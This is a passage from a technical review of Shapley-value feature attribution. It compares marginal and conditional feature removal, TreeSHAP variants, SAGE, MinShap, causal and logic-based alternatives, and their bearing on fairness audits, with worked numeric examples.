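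This is a special case of a formula that Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues give in *Shapley Residuals*. For f = b1·x1 + b2·x2 at the same input, the score of X1 is b1 + r·(b2 − b1)/2. In their example f = x1 + 3·x2, the scores are 1 + r and 3 − r. As the correlation r approaches 1, both scores approach 2, even though the weight on x2 is three times the weight on x1.

In the model that uses only X1, the score of X2 at other inputs is r·b·x2/2, which depends only on x2. At (0, 1) the prediction equals the average, but X2 scores r·b/2 and X1 scores −r·b/2. If an analyst plots the scores of X2 against its values, the points lie on a straight line with slope r·b/2, as they would if X2 had a weight of r·b/2 in the model and the features were independent.

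### Evidence from fitted models

Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on their model of diabetes progression, in which only three of the ten features have a nonzero weight. They explained its predictions for 20 patients. Conditional removal gave credit to the seven unused features, while a fixed baseline gave each of them zero.

Some of that credit may have nothing to do with correlation. The researchers estimated v(S) by averaging the model's predictions over the training patients whose values matched on every feature in S. If a patient shares no exact value with anyone else, the only match on any feature is that same patient, so v(S) equals the full prediction as soon as S contains one feature. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives all ten features equal scores. If the prediction is 50 points above average, each feature gets 5 points,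 even one that the model does not use and that is independent of all the others. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all the features did get identical scores.

They also tried counting patients as a match if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. This reduced the problem, but the scores changed with the cutoff, and they found no clear way to choose one.

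Janzing and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal on linear models, taking the true contribution of feature j to be its weight times the difference between x_j and its average. They ran simulations with three normally distributed features, one of which had a weight of zero, and with ten features, three of which had a weight of zero. Marginal removal gave scores closer to the true contributions, and its scores were most precise for the unused features. They also used real smartphone data on human activity, with 10,299 examples and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained one prediction. Marginal removal was again more accurate.

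The outcome follows largely from the choice of benchmark. For a linear model, the contributions that Janzing and colleagues used as the truth equal the exact Shapley values with marginal removal, so marginal scores could differ from them only through estimation error. The experiments add evidence that the gap between the two methods is noticeable on real data. Whether an unused feature should get zero when it is correlated with a used one is a separate question.

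### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional removal but simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into marginal removal. Kernel SHAP, their method for arbitrary models, uses this approximation. The version of SHAP that many people run therefore has the dummy property, although SHAP as originally defined does not.

Kernel SHAP, which fits a regression to the values of a sample of coalitions, may still give an unused feature a small nonzero score. If the sample is unbalanced, the regression can attribute some of the other features' interactions to the unused one. Adding features in random orders avoids this if the same background examples fill in the missing values before and after each feature is added, because every contribution of an unused feature is then exactly zero.

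For tree models, the software package SHAP offers two methods. The "interventional" method is marginal removal with a background dataset that the user supplies, and the "path-dependent" method needs no such dataset. Since version 0.47, the default setting has been "auto", which selects the interventional method if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reported that an earlier version also used the interventional method whenever it had a reference dataset. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default. Two analysts with the same model can therefore get different kinds of score without choosing either.

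The path-dependent method, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates v(S) by sending the input down each tree. At a node that splits on a feature in S, it follows the branch that matches the input. At a node that splits on any other feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training examples that went down each branch.

If no tree splits on a feature, adding that feature to S changes none of these steps, so its score is exactly zero. But the method can credit a feature that a tree splits on but does not use. In the earlier example, X1 equals Y and X2 agrees with Y 90% of the time. One tree splits only on X1. The other splits on X2 first and then on X1 in both branches, but its output is still x1.

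At the input (1, 1), the second tree has these path-dependent values:

- With no known features, v = 0.5.
- With X1 known, both branches of the first split lead to an output of 1, so v = 1.
- With X2 known, the method follows the branch for x2 = 1, where 90% of the training examples have x1 = 1, so v = 0.9.
- With both known, v = 1.

The score of X2 is ½ · 0.4 + ½ · 0 = 0.2, and X1 gets 0.3. The table compares the methods on both trees.

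| Method | X1, X2 in the tree that splits only on X1 | X1, X2 in the tree that splits on X2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional (marginal removal) | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional removal | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Path-dependent | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |

Marginal and conditional removal depend only on the function that the tree computes. The path-dependent method also depends on how the tree is built, and it gives the same result as marginal removal on one tree and conditional removal on the other. A nonzero path-dependent score therefore proves that some tree splits on the feature, but not that the model uses it. Analysts can supply background data if they want proof that the model uses the feature.

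Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar problem with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the product x1·x2·x3, with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, calculating the Shapley value for the whole network at once gives each feature 1/3. Deep SHAP gives x3 a score of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first. If the network multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets the 1/2.

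### Importance for the model's accuracy

SHAP scores explain the output for one input, while SAGE measures importance over a whole population. Raskutti and colleagues classify SAGE as a risk-based Shapley method. Its value v(S) is the amount by which the features in S reduce the expected loss, compared with predictions made without any features. The SAGE scores add up to the total reduction.

Shapley-style measures also depend on how features are removed. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, in which each variable after X1 equals the previous one plus independent noise. Let X1 and all the noise terms have variance 1. The variance of Y is then 4, which is also the mean squared error of the best prediction without any features. Knowing X1 alone lowers the error to 3, knowing X2 alone lowers it to 2, and knowing X3 alone lowers it to 1. Once we know a later variable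 in the chain, knowing the earlier ones does not lower the error further. The features' contributions in each order of adding them are as follows.

| Order of joining | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
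| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best model is f = x3, which uses neither X1 nor X2. X1 still gets 1/3 because it helps in the two orders where it comes first.

These values come from the best possible prediction for each coalition, which for f = x3 is the prediction that conditional removal gives. With marginal removal, the model's prediction is 0 for coalitions without X3 and x3 for coalitions with it, so the scores are 0, 0 and 3. The earlier proof also applies to measures based on loss, because a feature that never changes the predictions never changes their error.

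Raskutti and colleagues included two such chains in a simulation with 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. SAGE did worse on the chains than any other method they tested, because it gave high scores to the features in the middle.

The best-prediction version has one advantage over SHAP, which is that contributions cannot cancel out. Additional information cannot make the best possible prediction worse, so no contribution is negative. A score of exactly zero therefore means that the feature never reduces the error of the best possible prediction, whichever other features we know. This is a strong statement about the data, but it does not show whether a particular trained model uses the feature.

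### MinShap

Zheng and Raskutti want redundant features to score zero, so they use a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. In the chain, X1 and X2 then score 0 and X3 scores 1, as the last row of the table shows. They estimate the scores by training a model for each coalition in a sample of random orders.

A minimum of zero shows only that the feature adds nothing to at least one coalition. Zheng and Raskutti need a condition they call null monotonicity to conclude that the feature adds nothing when all the others are present. Under this condition, a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing the first.

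XOR violates this condition. Neither coin flip helps by itself, so both have a minimum contribution of zero. MinShap therefore misses every feature whose only effect is through an interaction of this kind. With squared error, the ordinary Shapley value gives each flip 1/8, because knowing both flips lowers the error from 1/4 to 0. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, MinShap gave zero to all the features when the outcome was a sum of products of independent features and when it was a version of XOR.

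Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the data contain no accidental independence, in which effects happen to cancel exactly. They also assume that the outcome does not cause any of the features, and call this standard in machine learning. Medical data often violate this second assumption, since many measurements are consequences of the disease, like the blood glucose reading in the diabetes example. MinShap can then give a useful feature a score of zero. In the suppressor example, X1 = Y + D and X2 = D, so the outcome causes X1. X2 helps predict Y only once X1 is known, so its MinShap score is zero, although its ordinary Shapley value is 1/4.

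In Zheng and Raskutti's own tests, with 20 features and 3,000 examples, MinShap selected the relevant features more accurately than LOCO or the Lasso, and its selections were usually more stable than LOCO's. The first of their four test outcomes includes the product x3·x4. X3 and X4 have a correlation of 0.5, so the expected product given x3 is 0.5·x3². Each feature is therefore informative by itself, and the test does not contradict the XOR result.

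Sampling error causes a further problem. When Raskutti and colleagues paired each useful feature with a near copy, each useful feature's smallest true contribution was small but still positive. However, the minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, and MinShap again gave every feature zero.

If two features are exact copies of each other, their MinShap and LOCO scores are both zero even without sampling error, because neither copy adds anything to the other.

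## Whether an unused feature that tracks a used one should get zero

Conditional removal gives credit to an unused feature that is correlated with one the model uses. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some have developed better ways to calculate conditional scores, while others argue that nobody should use them.

### The case for zero

The argument for giving an unused feature zero is older than SHAP. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. Both are correlated with each other and with the decisions, so correlations cannot show which one the software uses. The difference matters legally because the company might be able to defend selecting for lifting ability as a business necessity. The software approves 20%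 of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Replacing their lifting ability in the same way raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability has more influence on the decisions about women.

Janzing and colleagues turned this reasoning into an argument about SHAP. Its first premise is that an importance score should measure how a model's inputs cause its output. The second is that anyone can set the inputs independently, whatever the relations between features in the world. A person's age limits their years of work experience, but a clerk can type any two numbers into a form. If we set the inputs in S to the values x_S, the other inputs therefore keep the joint distribution they have in the population:

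E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The "do" means we set these values instead of observing them. The right-hand side is marginal removal, whereas conditional removal treats the values as observed. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal removal is the correct definition, though Lundberg and Lee had presented it as an approximation.

The argument relies only on the fact that a program's inputs cause its output, so it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Its second premise is hard to dispute for ordinary software. Most objections are to the first premise, or to what happens when the inputs take combinations of values that never occur in practice.

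### The data-manifold objection

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make the best-known case against marginal removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Like shuffling, marginal removal combines values from different people in one input, which usually puts that input off the manifold, the thin surface that real data occupy. Training does not control what the model does there, so two models that agree on all real data can get different scores.

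Frye and colleagues consider this a practical danger. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained models made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The retrained model's marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores were similar for both models. In their view, both models share a bias that the zero score hides.

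But the zero can be correct. If the other inputs predict a person's sex, a model can stop using the recorded sex and still treat men and women as before. The experiment is good evidence that a marginal score of zero does not make a model fair, but weaker evidence that the score misdescribes the model. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case, in which three classifiers use age and income differently but make nearly identical predictions on the data. It argues that telling them apart requires atypical inputs, such as those made by varying income while keeping age fixed.

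Another experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to rebut. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to 0 and the other fifteen close to 1, or the reverse. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Explanations using marginal removal got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

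This happens because splicing creates new outliers. If we take one value from a point near 0 and the rest from a point near 1, the result is unusual even if both points were normal. The attributions then fail to explain why the model flagged a particular point, but conditional removal is not the only remedy. Suppose the last fifteen features of an outlier are near 0, and we use a normal point near 0 as a fixed baseline. Replacing any of those fifteen features then changes almost nothing, so the first five should get nearly all the credit. A fixed baseline also has the dummy property. The errors may therefore come from averaging over unsuitable background points rather than from removing features without conditioning.

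Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that ignoring dependence can lead to very wrong explanations. They developed several methods for estimating conditional scores and compared them with Kernel SHAP, which uses marginal removal. With a linear model and three normally distributed features, all their methods did better than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a test with ten skewed features, their best method reduced the average error from 1.182 to 0.199.

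Aas and colleagues measure these errors against the exact conditional scores, which they define as the true ones, so the comparison cannot show that conditional removal is the right choice. In one of their tests, the outcome is the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature has no influence on it. A fitted linear model gives the tenth feature a weight close to zero. But if all ten features were almost perfectly correlated, that feature's "true" score would be about 10% of the total, and a method that gave it zero would count as inaccurate.

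The choice can still matter a great deal in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of related features that raised the predicted risk the most under their method lowered it the most under Kernel SHAP.

### A lending model that ignores race

Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to racial group A and half to racial group B. In group A, 90% live in the north of the city and 10% in the south, and in group B the proportions are reversed. The lender's model receives each applicant's race and postcode. It approves everyone from the north (an output of 1) and rejects everyone from the south (an output of 0), so it does not use race.

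For a rejected applicant from group B who lives in the south, the model outputs 0. The average output is 0.5, so the scores must add up to −0.5. With marginal removal, postcode gets the full −0.5 and race gets zero. With conditional removal, learning that the applicant belongs to group B lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0.1, so race gets ½ · (0.1 − 0.5) + ½ · (0 − 0) = −0.2 and postcode gets −0.3.

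The table compares this model with two others. One uses only race, approving group A and rejecting group B. The other averages the outputs of this model and the race-only model.

| Model | Marginal score of race | Conditional score of race |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only postcode | 0 | −0.2 |
| Averages the two | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Uses only race | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The marginal score of zero correctly describes how the model computes its decisions, since changing the race on the form would not change any of them. But the model approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and an auditor who took the zero as proof of equal treatment would miss this gap.

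The conditional score shows that something in the model tracks race, but it is easy to misread as direct use. The score for a model that never uses race differs by only 0.1 from the score for a model that uses only race. Approved applicants can also get misleading scores. For someone from group B who lives in the north, race scores −0.2 and postcode scores 0.7, although the model would have given that person the same output with "A" on the form.

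Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they scored body mass index along with these features, conditional removal gave it importance and reduced the importance of the others. They suggest using such scores to detect whether a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, but note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

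Marginal removal can also find the proxy if we apply it to the gap between the groups instead of to one person's output. Datta and colleagues propose measuring how much this gap shrinks when a feature's values are randomized. In the lending example, randomizing postcode gives both groups an approval rate of 50%, so postcode accounts for the entire gap of 80 points. Randomizing race leaves the gap unchanged. The method identifies both the disparity and the input that produces it, without suggesting that the model uses race.

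Another approach is to measure indirect influence explicitly. The method in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) alters the other features as little as possible until they no longer predict the sensitive one, then measures how much accuracy the model loses. For this lender, that would mean changing the recorded postcodes until they carry no information about race. Race's score would be the accuracy the model loses without that information. An unused feature can score high because the method is meant to include influence through proxies.

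### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal should depend on the purpose, because marginal scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data". They support this with one experiment for each kind of removal.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted default risk fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking.

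That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how far the output moves when we set the feature to its average. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the scale on which the change was measured. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature while the others stay fixed, which they can do on a form but often can't do with their finances. Still, it shows that advice based on conditional scores can lead applicants to change things that the model does not use.

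The second experiment used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. A Lasso model was trained to predict a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had left out but that were correlated with genes it used.

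Changing the model worked about as well. The Elastic Net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties, spreads weight over correlated genes by itself. Its marginal scores also recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's did. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants correlated genes to share the credit can therefore train a model that uses them all and keep a measure with the dummy property.

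Frye and colleagues give further evidence that conditional scores describe the data. If a model predicts the true probability of the outcome for every input, the conditional value v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S, which does not depend on the model. They tested this with a forest that predicted whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. Its conditional scores agreed with scores from 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of the ten features.

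Much of the dispute is therefore about which question to ask. Frye and colleagues ask how a model depends on the information in a feature, while Janzing and colleagues ask how it depends on the input itself. In the lending example, both groups can accept every number in the table and would disagree only about which column to call "importance".

### Faults that remain once the question is settled

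Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22 because each option has serious faults. Some of these faults are matters of fact that remain whatever purpose one chooses.

Conditional removal requires the distribution of the missing features given each possible set of known ones. With d features there are 2^d such sets, so analysts have to build additional models of the data, and errors in those models affect the scores. The scores also depend on which features analysts include, as the extra copies of X1 showed. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, adding an exact copy of one feature changes the score of a different feature.

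For example, let a and b be independent fair coin flips, let f = a·b, and consider the input (1, 1). The average output is 1/4, so the two features split the remaining 3/4 equally and get 3/8 each. If we add c, an exact copy of b, then a gets 5/12 while b and c get 1/6 each. The score of a has risen, and b and c together get 1/3, less than the 3/8 b had alone, although no prediction has changed. If b were a sensitive feature and c a perfect proxy for it, two audits of the same model could report different results depending on whether they included c. With marginal removal, adding an unused copy would not change the other scores.

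Marginal removal has a corresponding fault, which is that it is sensitive to model behaviour that never affects a real case. If a dataset includes X1, X2 and their product as features, nearly every spliced input breaks the relation between them. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the spliced inputs that Kernel SHAP uses.

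A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose discrimination changes the output for a real applicant by δ and disappears on every spliced input. The discrimination then affects v(S) only when S contains all d features, so the Shapley formula gives each feature an equal share, δ/d. With 20 features, the protected one gets a twentieth of the effect it causes. This does not violate the dummy property, because such a model uses every feature to tell real inputs from spliced ones. But marginal scores here badly understate how much the model relies on the protected feature for real people, so the data-manifold objection is correct in this case even for someone who only wants to know about the model.

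### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, raise a different objection to the causal argument for marginal removal. They say it covers only "engineer-level" causality, meaning what makes the model change its prediction. Scientists usually want to know what causes the outcome itself. If a model predicts disease from a symptom, changing the recorded symptom changes the prediction, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

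This does not refute Janzing and colleagues, who say they are concerned only with the causal relation between a program's inputs and its output. It also does not favour conditional removal, which Enouen and Liu use, because conditional scores do not distinguish causes from correlations either. In the lending example, race gets −0.2 whether it influences where people live or a third factor influences both.

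Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, do make this distinction. According to Martin and Haufe, these values explain the model's output but are based on the effect of setting a feature in the world, including its effects on other features. If race influences postcode, setting race to B makes a southern postcode more likely, and race gets −0.2 for the rejected applicant. If a third factor influences both, setting race leaves the postcode unchanged, and race gets zero. Asymmetric Shapley values can average over only those orders in which causes come before their effects. If race influences postcode, race comes first and gets −0.4, leaving −0.1 for postcode. Race can therefore get 0, −0.2 or −0.4 for the same model and applicant, depending on the assumed causes and the method. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation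 of the asymmetric version.

Martin and Haufe want scores that describe how features relate to the outcome, and they object to conditioning for another reason. In their breakfast example, carbohydrates help predict diabetes only once the blood glucose reading is known, so ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a spurious negative association with diabetes.

Their correction, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), observes the feature of interest but sets the others. In place of the usual contribution of X_j to a set S, it uses

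E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and averages these differences with the usual Shapley weights. If we set the glucose reading by hand, neither breakfast nor diabetes affects it any longer. Carbohydrates then tell us nothing about diabetes, so their score is zero.

Martin and Haufe assume that 15% of patients have diabetes and that carbohydrate intake is normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 25. Under these assumptions, for the patient with a glucose reading of 130 and a carbohydrate intake of 110, the probability of diabetes falls by 15 percentage points, to almost zero. Ordinary Shapley values assign −9 points to carbohydrates and −6 to glucose. With cc-Shapley, glucose still gets −6 but carbohydrates get zero, and no feature accounts for the other 9 points. Martin and Haufe accept that their scores need not add up to the total change, because treating the feature of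 interest differently from its context removes the spurious association.

They tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features, comparing a feature's association with the outcome before and after adding one other feature as context. When the added feature was mainly a common effect, observing it usually changed the association considerably, but setting it did not. In a second diabetes simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative association. The cc-Shapley values were correctly positive. On real measurements of eight proteins, the correction preserved a slight positive association between PKC and PKA that ordinary Shapley values had made mixed or negative. This result is less conclusive than the simulations because there are no true scores to compare it with.

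The method needs a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which. An algorithm could infer the graph in the linear simulations, but in general this takes expert knowledge. The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes, and it does not apply directly to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning. It requires two fitted models for every combination of feature and context, which is about 21 million models for 20 features.

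Even with a perfect graph, cc-Shapley describes the outcome, not a trained model. A good diabetes model relies heavily on carbohydrate intake, even though its cc-Shapley value is zero. If a doctor removed carbohydrate intake from the model for that reason, the best remaining model would give every patient with a reading of 130 an 18% probability of diabetes, whatever they had eaten.

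## What a zero score for a single prediction shows

A model can use a feature and still make some predictions that the feature cannot change. For example, if f = x1·x2, x2 cannot change the output when x1 = 0. A score of zero for x2 would be correct for that prediction but wrong for the model as a whole, which does use x2. A SHAP score alone doesn't show whether a feature can change a prediction or whether the model uses it. SHAP can give zero to the only feature that could change a prediction and a large score to one that could not.

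### When the deciding feature scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two independent features, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, the output is −1/2 for x2 = 0 and 3/2 for x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), the output is therefore 1, and changing x2 alone cannot alter it.

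The average output is 3/4. It is 1 if we know only that x1 = 1, and 5/4 if we know only that x2 = 1. The scores are therefore

φ(1) = ½ · (1 − ¾) + ½ · (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0,
φ(2) = ½ · (5/4 − ¾) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 1/4.

Learning x1 first raises the expected output by 1/4, but learning it after x2 lowers the expected output by 1/4, so the two contributions cancel. The score of x2 comes entirely from inputs with x1 = 0, where x2 does affect the output. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same values, so the dispute over how to remove features does not affect this example.

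The score of x2 can be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a general version of the example in which the outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, and the scores of x1 and x2 at (1, 1) are 0 and α. The example above has α = 1/4. With α = 100, x2 scores 100 for a prediction it cannot change. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same problem, so it does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

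None of this violates the dummy property, because the model uses both features. To call the scores misleading, we need a standard that applies to one prediction at a time.

### Relevance to a prediction

Létoffé and colleagues use a standard from logic. A set of features guarantees a prediction if every possible input with the same values for those features gets the same output. For numerical outputs, they allow a small tolerance. A guaranteeing set is minimal if removing any of its features ends the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set. At (1, 1) in their example, the only minimal set contains x1 alone, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

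This kind of relevance is defined for a model and a single input, whereas earlier sections called a feature irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome. This relevance also depends on the model's output for inputs that never occur. At (1, 1), only X1 is relevant to the prediction of model A, f = x1, but both features are relevant to the prediction of model B, f = (x1 + x2)/2.

A feature can be relevant to a prediction even if changing it alone has no effect. Let f = x1 OR x2, which is 1 if either feature is 1, and take the input (1, 1). Either feature alone guarantees an output of 1, so both are relevant, although we would have to change both to get a 0. In general, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can together change the output.

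A model does not use a feature exactly when the feature is relevant to none of its predictions. If the model uses feature j, some pair of inputs that differ only in j get different outputs. At either of these inputs, the other features do not guarantee the output, so every minimal set that guarantees it must contain j. If the model does not use j, no minimal set contains it, because any set that guarantees the output still does so after j is removed. Checking relevance at every input would therefore settle whether the model uses a feature, but finding the feature irrelevant at one input shows only that it does not matter for that prediction.

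### How often SHAP scores and relevance disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, calculated exact SHAP scores for all 65,536 functions that turn four binary features into a binary output, with all inputs equally likely. For 99.67% of the functions, SHAP gave a nonzero score to a feature that was irrelevant to the prediction on at least one of the 16 possible inputs. For 11.9%, it gave zero to a relevant feature on at least one input. Across all the functions, at most about 4% of the roughly one million predictions had a relevant feature with a score of zero.

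They also trained decision trees on six datasets with binary features. No relevant feature scored zero in these models, but an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of predictions, depending on the dataset. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that both kinds of mismatch can occur in a single prediction for any even number of binary features of four or more.

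One of the four-feature functions helps explain the nonzero scores. It returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 1 for five of the eight combinations of the other features, including the one in the input (0, 0, 0, 1). With the other three features fixed at those values, the output is therefore 1 for either value of x1. Yet x1 scores −0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.120 each of the other three features scores.

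The negative score makes sense. Learning that x1 = 0 lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 5/8, and the other features then raise it to 1. The score reflects that x1 counted against an output of 1, even though x1 could not have prevented that output. The score is useful for explaining how the features moved the output away from its average, but not for identifying which features could change it.

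### A corrected value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function with a v(S) that is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, v is 1 for every set that contains x1 and 0 for the others, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

With this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is not relevant to the prediction. A set that guarantees the prediction still does so when a feature is added, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. If j belongs to a minimal guaranteeing set, adding j to the rest of that set changes v from 0 to 1, so its score is positive. If j belongs to no minimal set, any set that guarantees the prediction with j also guarantees it without j, so all of j's contributions are 0.

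These scores are zero at every input exactly when the model does not use the feature. They therefore have the dummy property, and its converse holds if we examine all possible inputs. They also work for unordered classes, such as species of flower, for which an average output has no meaning.

However, like mutual information, they discard the size of a feature's effect. In f = x1 + 0.1·x3, where x1 and x3 are coin flips, only the two features together guarantee the exact output, so each scores 1/2. Which features count as relevant also depends on how large a change in output we ignore. If we ignore changes of up to 0.1, x1 scores 1 and x3 scores 0.

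Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, acknowledge a related weakness in the value function. It gives 0 to every set of features that doesn't guarantee the prediction, whether the set rules out nearly every input with a different output or none. Their alternative, AxFi, starts from the minimal sets of features that can change the output. For each set, it counts the inputs that differ from the original in exactly those features and get a different output, then divides the count equally among the features. A feature's score is the sum of its shares divided by the number of sets.

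In the example with three features, any two features guarantee the prediction but no single feature does, so each has a corrected SHAP score of 1/3. Changing x1 and x2 together can change the output in one way, changing x1 and x3 in four ways, and changing x2 and x3 in two ways. The AxFi scores are therefore 5/6 for x1, 1/2 for x2 and 1 for x3, which ranks x3 first. AxFi also gives zero to exactly the features that are not relevant.

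That requirement therefore determines which features score zero but not how to rank the others. The same problem arises in database research. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query, and compares a Shapley value based on 0 and 1 with a simpler score. The simpler score gives each fact 1/k for every minimal set of k facts that contains it and suffices for the answer. A fact that suffices alone gets the highest possible Shapley value, but its simpler score is only 1, while a fact in three minimal pairs scores 3/2. The paper finds no conceptual reason to prefer either method.

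### nuSHAP compared with SHAP

Corrected scores can be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of logical circuits for which exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant to a prediction is NP-complete. Relevance could be decided by checking whether the feature's corrected score is zero, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute corrected scores for all such circuits unless P = NP.

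Marques-Silva and colleagues' software tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by adding features in random orders. It checks each set of features against a sample of inputs instead of all possible inputs. A set passes if every sampled input with the same values for those features gets the same output.

This shortcut weakens the guarantee. If the sample contains only real data, X2 in model A always equals X1, so it appears to guarantee the output. Each feature then scores 1/2, although the model does not use X2. Any feature can appear to guarantee the output if no sampled input with a different output has the same value for that feature as the input being explained. This is more likely when the sample is small and the features take many values. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are accurate for the sample but not always for the model. They also note that a relevant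 feature can get an estimate of zero.

They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, giving both tools the same sampled inputs. For each prediction, they ranked the features by each tool's scores and measured how much the two top fives overlapped, with most weight on the highest ranks. The table shows the results when SHAP's features are ranked by absolute value. The last column is the average overlap for two random rankings, calculated from the settings they report.

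| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Lowest and highest | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.27, 0.94 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.32, 0.95 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.12, 0.97 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.05, 0.88 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.00, 0.77 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.00, 0.91 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.05, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.00, 0.69 | 0.02 |
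| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.00, 0.88 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 0.03, 0.88 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.06 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two sets of scores, but the table supports this only for the MNIST images of digits. On every other dataset the agreement is well above chance, and on iris it is high. They are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1. This may be a property of the metric, because if it stops counting at fifth place, identical rankings score only 0.97, or 0.94 with four features. The highest values in the table for corral and iris are 0.97 and 0.94, respectively.

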